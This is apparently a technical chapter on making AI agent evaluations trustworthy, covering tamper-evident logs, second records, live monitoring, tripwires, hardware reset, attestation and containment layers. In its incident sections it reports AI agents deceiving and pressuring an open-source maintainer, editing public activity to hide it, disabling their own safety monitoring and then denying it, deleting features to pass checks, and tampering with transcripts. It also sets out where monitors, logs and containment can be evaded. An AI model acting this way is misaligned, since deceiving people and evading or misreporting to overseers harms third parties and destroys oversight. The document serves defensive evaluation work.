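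An entry can also be wrong from the start, for example if the payroll harness records an error message as a pass. Isolation can make the recorded times less accurate, because most computers correct their clocks over a network, and without one a clock can drift by a second or more a day. After a few weeks, the log might seem to show the scorer marking a program before the agent had finished it. The testers can solve this problem by setting up a shared clock inside the room.

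An air gap keeps remote intruders away from the logs, but an agent that can write to the log file or an engineer with the administrator password can still change them. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

Finally, even a perfect log is no help if nobody reads it. Anthropic found break-ins in its stored transcripts months after they happened. An air gap makes late reading more likely because engineers can't watch the run from their desks, and the log may stay in the room until somebody carries out a disk. If that happens every Friday, nobody outside will learn about a problem that occurs on Monday until four days later, and the agent may have spoiled several more tests by then.

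### Hash chains

Hashing a finished log protects it only from that moment on. A hash chain protects each entry soon after the harness adds it, because every new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i).

The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h(0). Here is a chain for a small part of the payroll test, with invented four-character hashes instead of the usual 64-character ones.

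| i | Entry | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agent opens program 17 | H(0000, entry 1) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:06, agent deletes the overtime feature | H(7c1e, entry 2) | b93a |
| 3 | 10:09, scorer records a pass | H(b93a, entry 3) | 25d8 |

If somebody later changes "deletes" to "repairs", a reviewer who recomputes the second hash will no longer get b93a, so the change is obvious. Removing or moving the entry would also break the chain.

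However, a person who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash. The new chain will be consistent, and the only difference a reviewer could notice is that it no longer ends in 25d8. The reviewer therefore needs a copy of the original final hash from somewhere the person couldn't reach, so the testers have to deposit the latest hash with another party while the test is still running. The copy also reveals whether anybody has cut entries off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. Entries added since the last deposit are still exposed, so a laboratory that deposits a hash every ten minutes has up to ten minutes of log at risk.

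An air gap is hardly an obstacle to this, because a technician can print 64 characters on a slip of paper and carry it out of the room.

The idea is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey later found a way to protect the entries a machine had written before an intruder took it over. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, so that proving one entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, instead of the hundreds of thousands a simple chain might need.

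None of these methods can show that the first entry was true. If the agent really opened program 71 at 10:02 but the entry records something else, the chain will preserve the mistake. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making a harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs of agents' actions, lists completeness as a "non-goal" because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

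### A second record from outside

Careful reading does not reliably reveal that a log is false or incomplete. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records and asked AI and human readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three human readers flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. The researchers chose alterations that were hard to spot, so readers would probably catch cruder ones more often.

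A second record, written by something other than the harness, worked far better. A harness has to call the model and act on the test environment, so Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger at those two points and compared it with the harness's log. The harness had omitted any item that appeared only in the ledger and invented any that appeared only in the log. On runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. This is a strong result, although with a sample of 84 the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 3.6%.

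Most laboratories would have to add such a ledger themselves. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software.

Who controls the second record also matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed, hash-chained log shows three emails to outside addresses. The log passes verification, but the company's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four emails from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unrecorded route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record doesn't settle which of these happened, but without it nobody checking the log would know about the fourth email.

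Zhao sorts claims about an agent into supported, contradicted and undecidable. One genuine record of a deletion contradicts the claim that the payroll agent never deleted a feature to pass a check, even if the rest of the log is missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the testers also need evidence that the log captured every command. If a disk failure destroyed an hour of the log and the rest shows no deletion, the claim is undecidable, and the testers should report the missing hour instead of saying that they found nothing wrong. Zhao proves that signatures and hash chains can't show that a log is complete when the party under audit writes the only record, because leaving out an action changes none of the entries they protect.

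An air gap makes independent records harder to find. When an agent works online, mail gateways, websites and model providers keep their own records of its actions. In the study by Dai and colleagues, for example, the model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the ledger exactly. An isolated laboratory that runs the model on its own machines has no outside provider to supply such copies. It can still get a second record from the server that runs the model and a third from the host machine, which can list the programs that ran and the files that changed, but one team may control all of these.

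The usual safeguard is to give the test and the log storage separate administrators. The people who run the test can add to the log but can't delete anything, and the people who run the log storage have no part in the test. Altering a result without leaving a trace then takes at least two people. The storage can also be append-only, so that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or removed, often until a fixed date. This is of limited use if the test team also administers the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's own control may reveal tampering, but people still have to trust the operator. The log machine must also be running the software its administrators think it is. They can check this through attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of what it has loaded.

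Testers should decide in advance how long to keep records. Australia's *Guidelines for security assurance* (2026) recommend a monitoring policy that covers how long to keep logs, which events to log and how staff will monitor them. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a rule that deleted transcripts after three months would have destroyed the evidence.

### Getting records out of an isolated room

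A one-way link can carry the log out as the test runs, so people elsewhere can read it and store a copy the agent can't reach. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at the inside end and only a detector at the outside end. The outside end can't produce light, so the fibre can't carry data back in, whatever software is running on either side.

In an ordinary network transfer, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats anything that went missing. A one-way link can't carry those confirmations back, so the sender can't detect losses. Testers can number the log entries, send each one several times and keep a full copy inside the room. If each transmission had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of three copies of an entry all failing would be one in a billion. Real failures tend to come in bursts, such as when the receiving machine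 restarts, so the copies should go out at different times. The numbering and the hash chain reveal any remaining gap, and a technician can then fetch the missing entries by hand.

Another drawback is that the link can carry information from the agent out of the room. Logs contain commands and text that the agent wrote, so anyone who reads them sees whatever the agent put there. Babcock and colleagues warned that beyond some level of intelligence, "even log files and metrics should be handled with great care". Many laboratories now use AI models to review logs, and the agent's text could influence those models. A model that reads logs should therefore treat them only as evidence, and it should have no tools for carrying out instructions it finds in them.

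Because the link carries nothing back into the room, someone outside who sees a serious problem has to phone a person in the room or rely on an automatic check already inside.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

AISI's July test shows how much can happen before anyone reads the log. The institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs in total, in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking.

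On the morning of 28 July, general network monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AISI declared a security incident, and within about an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

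A full review of the transcripts, using automated scans and expert readers, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor guide to other settings, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

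In the most serious case, the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The edits might have misled someone reading the public page, but AISI also had its own transcripts. Agents also sent real people messages, some containing harmful files, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might carry them out.

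The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that the outcome had rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The sandbox's design allowed agents to reach strangers without escaping. AISI reported that no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack the institute's systems.

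The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, so AISI took about three days to notice them and an hour to stop them. Faster detection could have prevented most of the activity, but shortening the hour it took to respond would have made very little difference. AISI drew the same conclusion, noting that it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that such monitoring might have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

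An air gap would have kept the agents away from those people, but it would also have removed the outgoing traffic that led to the agents' detection. If an agent in an isolated room tried to deceive an imitation maintainer, no unusual data would leave the building for a network monitor to detect. A laboratory that disconnects its tests therefore has to monitor what the agent does inside the test environment instead.

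AISI promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. The review includes planning for a capable model that tries to exceed its remit, and checking that the intended route to a solution works. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt left the agent with no apparent way to succeed except by going beyond the task. This doesn't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

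The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests in the meantime. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations.

### Monitoring a test as it runs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives some of the few published figures on continuous monitoring. It describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert suggests a serious security violation,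 staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, even if everyone met the deadlines. That is much better than three days, but an hour was long enough for real systems to run the malicious package that Mythos 5 published in one of Anthropic's tests. The 30-minute figure for alerts is also a target, so it doesn't show how quickly alerts arrive in practice or how much the detectors miss.

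OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between tasks. A test that needs 1,000 hours of processor time would need about 200 more for monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company didn't say what share of its total computing is monitored, so outsiders can't work out how much computing power the monitoring uses overall. In an isolated laboratory, the monitoring models and the processors that run them must also be inside the room. An outside tester who reaches a model only through its developer's API normally can't inspect its internal activity.

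OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, describes a later, more developed version of the system, with four automated layers before human responders take over: the detectors, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is sensible because a monitor that has never raised an alarm may be broken.

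Some of the signals that monitoring systems use are getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable and found that many were declining, some faster than AISI had expected. A model's written reasoning can't replace an external record because it is the model's own report of what it is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

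Monitors also need protection from the agents they watch. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents at the company had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

### Checks that stop a run

An automatic check, or tripwire, can stop a test within seconds, without waiting for anyone to read an alert. Babcock and colleagues described two kinds. One is a test inside the AI software that fails if the system stops working as its developers intended. The other is an intrusion detector that halts the run if the system gets through part of its containment or explores somewhere it shouldn't. They preferred to put detectors in the outer layers of the container, where they would be harder for the system to notice or get round.

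For the payroll test, the harness could stop the run if the agent's environment tried to open the folder that holds the answer key. It could also stop the run whenever the second recorder stopped recording, so that no part of the test went unrecorded. Attempts to contact the internet should all fail in an air-gapped test, but they are harder to judge because many ordinary programs check for updates when they start. Stopping for every attempt would end many harmless runs, so the harness might record the attempts and let a person decide whether to stop the run.

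Even rare mistakes add up in a long test. Suppose that a check wrongly fires on one action in 10,000, independently each time. The chance that it interrupts a harmless run of n actions is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

The chance of a false alarm is about 5% for a run of 500 actions, but 39% for a run of 5,000. False alarms would therefore remove the longest runs most often, which are likely to be attempts at the hardest tasks. If the testers discarded every interrupted run, their score would mostly reflect performance on the easier tasks. They need to report how many runs the check stopped and why, and repeat those it stopped by mistake.

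ASD advises testers to try out their emergency shutdown procedures and to make sure that operators can isolate systems or end a test when they need to. In an isolated room, somebody on site needs to know how to do this and have the authority to act without first calling a manager. If it is safe to wait, that person should save the logs and the state of the machine before switching it off, because anything held only in memory will be lost.

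## Returning hardware to a known state

After saving the logs, testers usually want to reuse the machine for the next test. Its hardware state is everything stored in it that can affect a later run, including the contents of its disks, memory and firmware. An air gap doesn't prevent this effect, because anything one test leaves behind is already inside the gap. A secure reset returns the machine to a known clean state, and Babcock and colleagues made it one of their six requirements for a test container.

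### What one test can leave for the next

Suppose the payroll agent saves notes about program 17 in a folder that nobody clears. The next model finds them, and its score partly reflects the first model's work. Deleting the folder may not be enough, because most systems only mark a deleted file's space as free and leave the contents until something overwrites them.

Main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but a busy test machine may run for weeks without a restart. Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe an accidental case in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They were measuring how much a security feature slows down AI models, and one early run showed a 16% slowdown when the true figure was 2%. Earlier programs had left the GPU in a state where it appeared fully busy but did less work, so they took their published measurements only after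 a clean restart. In an eight-hour test, a 16% loss of speed would deprive an agent of about an hour and a quarter of working time, and the task files would not show why.

Firmware survives a restart because it sits in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power (NIST, *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?*, 2018). A computer may have tens or hundreds of small controllers with programmable firmware, according to *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), the draft of NIST's guidance on the subject. Disks, network cards and GPUs all have their own firmware, and so do some power supplies and fans.

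Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the server when its operating system isn't running, for example to restart it remotely after a crash. The controller usually stays on while the server is off, so switching off the server doesn't reset it.

| Action | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a virtual machine | The operating system and files inside it | The host machine, its disks and all firmware |
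| Switching the server off and on | Main memory and most of the processors' working state | Disks, firmware and usually the management controller |
| Wiping the disks and reinstalling | The operating system, the test software and the task files | Firmware and its settings, including the disks' own |
| Rewriting firmware | The code on every device that the update tool covers | Devices that the tool doesn't cover, and possibly some settings |

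Rebuilding a virtual machine takes little time, so testers can do it after every run. Rebuilding is often enough, because a well-configured virtual machine never gives the agent access to the host's firmware. But this assumes the agent stayed inside the virtual machine. If it may have taken control of the host, as happened at OpenAI in July, the testers have to reset the host too.

None of these actions clears a shared service on another machine, such as the package service where OpenAI's agents found material from earlier runs.

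### Protect, detect and recover

NIST's guidance, Special Publication 800-193, sets out three functions for each device that has firmware.

Protection means the device accepts only authorised changes. Before installing an update, it checks a digital signature to confirm that the code comes from an approved source, usually the manufacturer. Settings, such as the boot order that determines which disk a machine starts from, are harder to protect because operating systems and drivers have good reasons to change them. Regenscheid points out that a malicious program may be able to use the approved route to make a change that is correctly formed but wrong.

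Detection means finding unauthorized changes to firmware or important settings. The check has to start from a root of trust, a component that the others rely on and that nothing else in the machine checks. An intruder who could also rewrite that component could make it report that nothing had changed.

Recovery means putting back a good copy. The guidance covers only firmware and its important settings, so the testers still have to reinstall the operating system and the test. Because an air-gapped machine can't download the good copy, somebody has to store it in the machine beforehand or carry it in.

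Recovery protects availability as well as integrity. According to NIST, a successful attack on firmware could leave a system inoperable, perhaps permanently, or require the manufacturer to reprogram it. A laboratory with only one isolated GPU server would then be unable to run tests for a while.

NIST published the final version in May 2018 and does not appear to have revised it since. It is still in use. For example, OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of a firmware specification, builds on the same three functions. The guidance is mainly for engineers who design devices. A laboratory can't easily add these functions to a server that lacks them, so it needs to ask about them before buying one.

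### Measured boot step by step

When a device checks its own firmware, testers have to trust the device's result. Measured boot instead produces evidence that they can check on a different machine. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* explains that secure boot checks signatures and refuses to run code that fails, while measured boot lets the code run but records exactly what it was. An old version of the firmware with a known flaw may still have a valid signature and pass secure boot, but the measured boot record would show that it was the old version.

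The record is in a register, a small store inside a protected chip. On many machines this is a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that holds cryptographic keys and measurements. The process works like this:

1. The machine starts, and the register goes back to a fixed value, such as zero.
2. A small piece of starting code, the root of trust, computes the hash of the boot firmware and passes it to the chip.
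3. The chip combines this hash with the register's current value and stores the result. Only then does the boot firmware run.
4. The boot firmware does the same for the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. The boot loader does it for the operating system, which can do it for the test software.
5. A second computer, the verifier, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
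6. The chip signs the register's value and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip.
7. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the register's value. If the value is the one it expects, the machine loaded the expected software.

Steps 5 to 7 are attestation. The random number stops a dishonest machine from sending last month's report. In step 3 the chip computes

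R(new) = H(R(old), component hash),

which is the same construction as a hash-chained log. Here is an example with invented four-character values, in which somebody has altered the boot loader.

| Component | Register on a clean machine | Register after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0000 | 0000 |
| Boot firmware | 91c4 | 91c4 |
| Boot loader | 5e60 | c83d |
| Operating system | a7f2 | 4491 |

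The operating system is identical in both columns, but the last value differs because it depends on everything recorded before it. The altered boot loader can't hide the change, because the chip recorded the boot loader's hash before running it, and software can only add to the register, not set it to a chosen value. To get back to a7f2, the boot loader would have to find an input that turns c83d into a7f2, which a good hash function makes impractical.

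The verifier also needs to know which values to expect. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends software that anyone can rebuild from public source code to get a bit-for-bit identical file. An independent person can then compute the expected hash without trusting the people who run the machine. Without this, the testers can tell that a machine is running the same software as before, but not what that software is.

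Legitimate updates change the hashes too, so someone has to maintain the list of expected values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for a system that assesses funding applications, notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how up to date the list is.

For the payroll test, the testers could check the machine before the first run, restart it after the last one and check it again. If both checks passed, that would show that none of the measured components had lasting changes. The verifier can be a laptop in the same room, so the checks don't need an outside connection.

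### What a matching report leaves open

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) states that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". The testers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which issues the certificates that show a signature came from a genuine chip. If the chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its keys, a signature no longer proves much.

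Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of code in the processor because they are closed source. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because those layers are the same for every customer, so a dishonest operator can't use them to target one victim. A verifier can also reject versions older than a chosen minimum. These are good answers to concerns about dishonest operators, but they don't rule out a flaw that affects every customer. Researchers have found such flaws in this kind of hardware, and a verifier behind an air gap will keep accepting a faulty version until somebody carries in a new minimum.

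Measured boot can also miss some devices' firmware, because it records only the code that the main processor runs as it starts. Regenscheid describes two kinds of firmware that a network card or GPU can have: one that the main processor loads during start-up and one that runs on the card's own controller. The measurement will normally include the first kind, but it will include the second only if the card can report on itself. A fan or power supply probably can't.

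The report also describes what the machine loaded, which may differ from what it is running an hour later. Trask and colleagues give the example of a machine that allows remote logins, where an administrator could send out an accurate report and then log in and change the code. They propose an operating system with remote login, keyboard, mouse and screen disabled. Testers can also have the operating system record the hash of each program as it loads, although this won't reveal a change to a program already in memory. Restarting the machine normally removes such a change, and a fresh measurement can then show whether the start-up software is still intact.

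Finally, a model's weights aren't part of the start-up software. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* warns that attesting a model version means measuring the model itself, which not all current systems do. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes one way to do this. An open-source server program, which the verifier has already checked, computes the hash of the weights as it loads them and includes it in the signed evidence. This would reveal the mistake if a technician loaded last month's weights, even if the weights are secret and the verifier sees only their hash.

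### Graphics processors and clusters

GPUs make this harder. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues singled them out as a weakness of virtual machines, because GPUs had very complex firmware and shared memory with the host but lacked the protections that ordinary processors had. A program normally reaches the GPU through a driver, which is software with high privileges in the operating system. Testers often give a virtual machine direct control of a GPU so that it runs faster. Deleting the virtual machine leaves the GPU in place, so they have to reset it separately.

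The hardware has improved since 2016. Asad and Grunseid describe a "confidential computing" mode on recent Nvidia GPUs, in which the GPU starts in a protected state and encrypts its link to the main processor. The GPU also produces its own attestation report and releases session keys only after every report in the chain has passed. Testers can therefore check the GPU as well as the server around it.

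This protective mode disables detailed profiling and some precise timers, because they could leak information about what the GPU is doing. Testers will have less data for working out why a program ran slowly, and tests that measure speed need a different clock.

A large model may need eight GPUs, with fast links between them, and a training run may need thousands. Every server has disks, firmware and a management controller, and the cluster adds network switches and shared storage. Small error rates then matter a great deal. If each reset works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 servers in a cluster are clean is

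0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A cluster has too many machines to check by hand, so it needs automatic measurement and a rule that a server can't rejoin until its measurements match the known state.

Sharing hardware also makes it harder to keep experiments separate. Virtual machines on one server have separate files and operating systems but share physical components, and the weaknesses OpenAI reported in October 2026 included ways for supposedly isolated tasks on shared hardware to exchange information. The simplest defence is to run one test at a time on each machine and reset it between tests, but this leaves expensive hardware idle more often. Testers who can't afford that could at least run attempts at the same task on different machines, since information leaked between those attempts would be the most useful.

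### Running a test inside attested hardware

Several research groups have also used attestation to help keep an outside tester's questions secret from a model's developer, and the developer's weights secret from the tester. Both can send their material to an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Each party checks the enclave's signed report before sending anything.

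*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that starts each user's session in a new virtual machine with blank memory and no permanent storage, so there is very little to reset afterwards. The researchers built an early version on Amazon's cloud and used it to run three benchmarks on a small Llama model inside an enclave. The enclave then signed a statement that tied the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data.

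Amazon's enclaves had no GPUs, so the work had to run on a general-purpose processor. That alone raised the cost of processing 100,000 tokens from $0.12 on an ordinary GPU to $2.61. Using an enclave raised it to $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost. At the recorded speeds, 1,000 tokens took about nine minutes in the enclave and five seconds on the GPU.

Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the full version scored 58.9% on the GPU. They attribute the gap to the lower precision and a difference in how much text each version could take in. Their signed statement correctly identified the compressed model, but a reader who mistook its score for the full model's would have underestimated the full model's ability.

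GPU enclaves have removed most of these problems. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a pilot in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered secret questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, inside an enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU. They also ran a private set of questions with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They believe this was the first time the technology had protected both one organisation's advanced commercial model and another's secret benchmark at once. A 2024 pilot used GPT-2, by then a very old model, and five rows of data.

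Google owned both the model and the cloud in the 2026 pilot, so the testers relied on the chip makers' protections to keep their questions from Google. The party that starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers, and code runs only if both parties approve it.

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%, a figure from a 2023 paper. Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured the slowdown directly in *Confidential LLM Inference* and found that H100 GPUs processed 4–8% less text per second in protected mode. The loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the newer H200, with no further slowdown from its own additional attestation software. Asad and Grunseid tested the still newer B200.

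| Measurement | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | General-purpose processors | 2.2 times the price |
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 GPUs | 4–8% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 GPUs | About 1–3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 GPUs | 30–40% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, training a model | Eight B200 GPUs | 10–13% less throughput |

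Standard software slows down more than well-configured software in protected mode because it sends many small commands to the GPU, and each command takes slightly longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. After Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, each step took 1.04 times as long.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, studied speed and did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. They also didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take. For testers who restart the machine before every short run, that delay could easily matter more than a 3% slowdown.

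The pilots used sets of questions, but a test of an agent produces a long series of actions, and having the hardware sign each one would be slow. In *KNOX* (2026), a proposed system for regulators, the enclave creates a signing key when it starts, and the hardware attests to that key once. The enclave can then sign records quickly, and a verifier can check a whole run offline from the saved record and one hardware report. The check distinguishes a complete record from an unfinished or altered one. The record also includes hashes of the weights of every model involved, including any used as a judge. An air-gapped laboratory could carry the record out on a disk for outsiders to check without visiting.

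An enclave protects its contents from the outside, which is roughly the reverse of containment. If an agent and its answer key are in the same enclave and the agent can write to the key, encrypted memory won't stop the agent from changing it. Schnabl and colleagues therefore ran the model in a further sandbox within the enclave. Enclaves don't replace an air gap either, since both pilots ran in the cloud, but a laboratory could in principle use the two together.

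### Whether an AI system has altered its test hardware

There appears to be no public report of an AI system making a lasting change to hardware or firmware during a test. Babcock and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an unsafe AGI might hide dormant copies of itself in device firmware, but they cited no example. The closest real events, such as the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, have involved software.

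The lack of reported firmware changes would be more reassuring if laboratories routinely checked for them. Such a change would survive a disk wipe and probably not appear in the test harness's log. Administrator control can also include the ability to update firmware, so after an incident like OpenAI's, a laboratory without firmware measurements would have trouble showing that the hardware was unaffected.

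Tampering by people is a better-established reason to check hardware than tampering by AI systems. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list the security risks when outsiders test a developer's model. Its seven categories include manipulation of the model, stolen login details and access that persists. The paper also treats access to the computing infrastructure as a separate category of access with its own risks, and it considers attackers with government backing. An attacker with that backing and access could alter a machine that several later tests will use, whether or not any AI system ever tries to.

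The supply chain matters for the same reason. A server contains parts from many manufacturers and passes through warehouses and installers before it reaches the isolated room. Somebody could alter it at any of these points. Mistakes can have similar effects, for example if a technician fits a replacement card with older firmware.

Measured boot can reveal some of these changes, but only if the testers get the expected values from the manufacturer or from somebody who has rebuilt the software from its source code. If they take the values from the server on the day it arrives, and somebody has already altered the server, every later report will match those values.

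## Combining measures, and what they cost

No single measure makes a test trustworthy, so a laboratory has to combine several. The table lists nine things an AI test needs and one way to provide each. Network isolation provides the first.

| What the test needs | Measure | Evidence it produces | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with outside systems | Network isolation, at its strongest an air gap | Inspection of cables and radios, and a failed connection attempt before each run | Files that people carry in and out, and anything that happens inside |
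| The approved tasks and answers | Signed hashes, with master copies on another machine | Hashes that match before and after the test | Mistakes that were there when the testers signed |
| Scores that reflect real work | A separate scorer that marks frozen submissions | Marks that a second machine can reproduce | Narrow checks, and answers the model met in training |
| A complete and unaltered log | A second recorder, and a hash chain with copies held elsewhere | Two records that agree | Events that neither recorder saw, or one team in charge of both |
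| A quick stop if something goes wrong | Live monitoring, tripwires and rehearsed shutdowns | Alert times and the results of drills | Behaviour the monitor misses, or a switch that fails on the day |
| A clean machine | Secure reset and attestation | A signed report that matches the expected values | Firmware that the report doesn't cover |
| No messages between runs | One test per machine, and no shared service that agents can write to | Configuration records and a search for leftover files | Physical components that runs still share |
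| A repeatable result | Recorded settings and several runs | Similar scores from the repeats | Chance, and differences between processors |
| A result that applies to real use | Realistic replicas, then supervised live work | A comparison of behaviour in the two | A model that recognises the test, and situations nobody foresaw |

Testers can easily neglect to keep evidence of the measures they take. If a technician resets a server and writes nothing down, the server may be clean, but a reviewer six months later can't know that and so can't base a decision on it.

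Several measures also depend on one another. The test machine computes the hashes of files that a technician carries in, so a match means little if somebody has altered that machine. A separate scorer can stop an agent from changing its own score, but only the log will show whether the agent passed by deleting a feature.

The payroll company doesn't need the strongest version of every measure. Signed hashes, a separate scorer and a second recorder might take its engineers a week or two to set up, and they address some of the most likely causes of a wrong score. Attested hardware is harder to justify when an engineer can undo the model's repairs. A developer measuring whether a model can break into a power station has good reason to want all nine measures.

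### Layers that fail together

Suppose a test has three layers of containment: a sandbox, a firewall and a monitor that stops the run. An agent that tries to get out has a 5% chance of beating each one. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000.

Now add a 1% chance that some shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats all three at once. The chance of complete failure becomes

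0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1%, which is roughly 80 times higher. Over 10,000 attempts, that is about 100 escapes on average instead of one or two.

The same formula shows which improvements would help. All the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared cause | 0.0125% |
| Three layers and a 1% shared cause | 1.01% |
| A fourth layer, with the same shared cause | 1.00% |
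| Three much better layers (1% each), with the same shared cause | 1.00% |
| The original three layers, with the shared cause cut to 0.1% | 0.11% |

Once a shared cause accounts for most of the risk, adding a layer or greatly improving the existing ones barely reduces it. OpenAI drew a similar lesson in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, writing that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls and that nobody should assume any one control is fully robust.

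Credentials are one shared cause of failure, as OpenAI found when many of its sandboxes used the same login details for the package service. Giving each run separate credentials removes this link, and having them expire after an hour limits how long a stolen one can be used.

A supplier can also be a shared cause of failure, even for competing organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI both hired Irregular to run hacking exercises, and models from both companies got internet access they were not supposed to have. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses requests to turn on internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. Software can be a shared cause too, since three sandboxes that run on the same company's virtual machine product may share a flaw.

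Administrators are harder to separate, especially in a small organisation. If one engineer can change the firewall, edit the stored logs and replace the answer key, one mistake or stolen password can undo all of those protections. A system could also bypass the technical layers by gaining control through its output, for example by persuading a developer to help it. Babcock and colleagues considered this more critical to prevent than an ordinary escape because it reduces the effective depth of the whole container.

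AI models may also be becoming a shared cause of failure. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A monitor built from the same model as the agent could have the same blind spots, and it is hard to estimate how often this happens. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its teams in testing its defences. Cathedral's researchers bring different experience, but they will also be using OpenAI's models, so the two groups are only partly independent.

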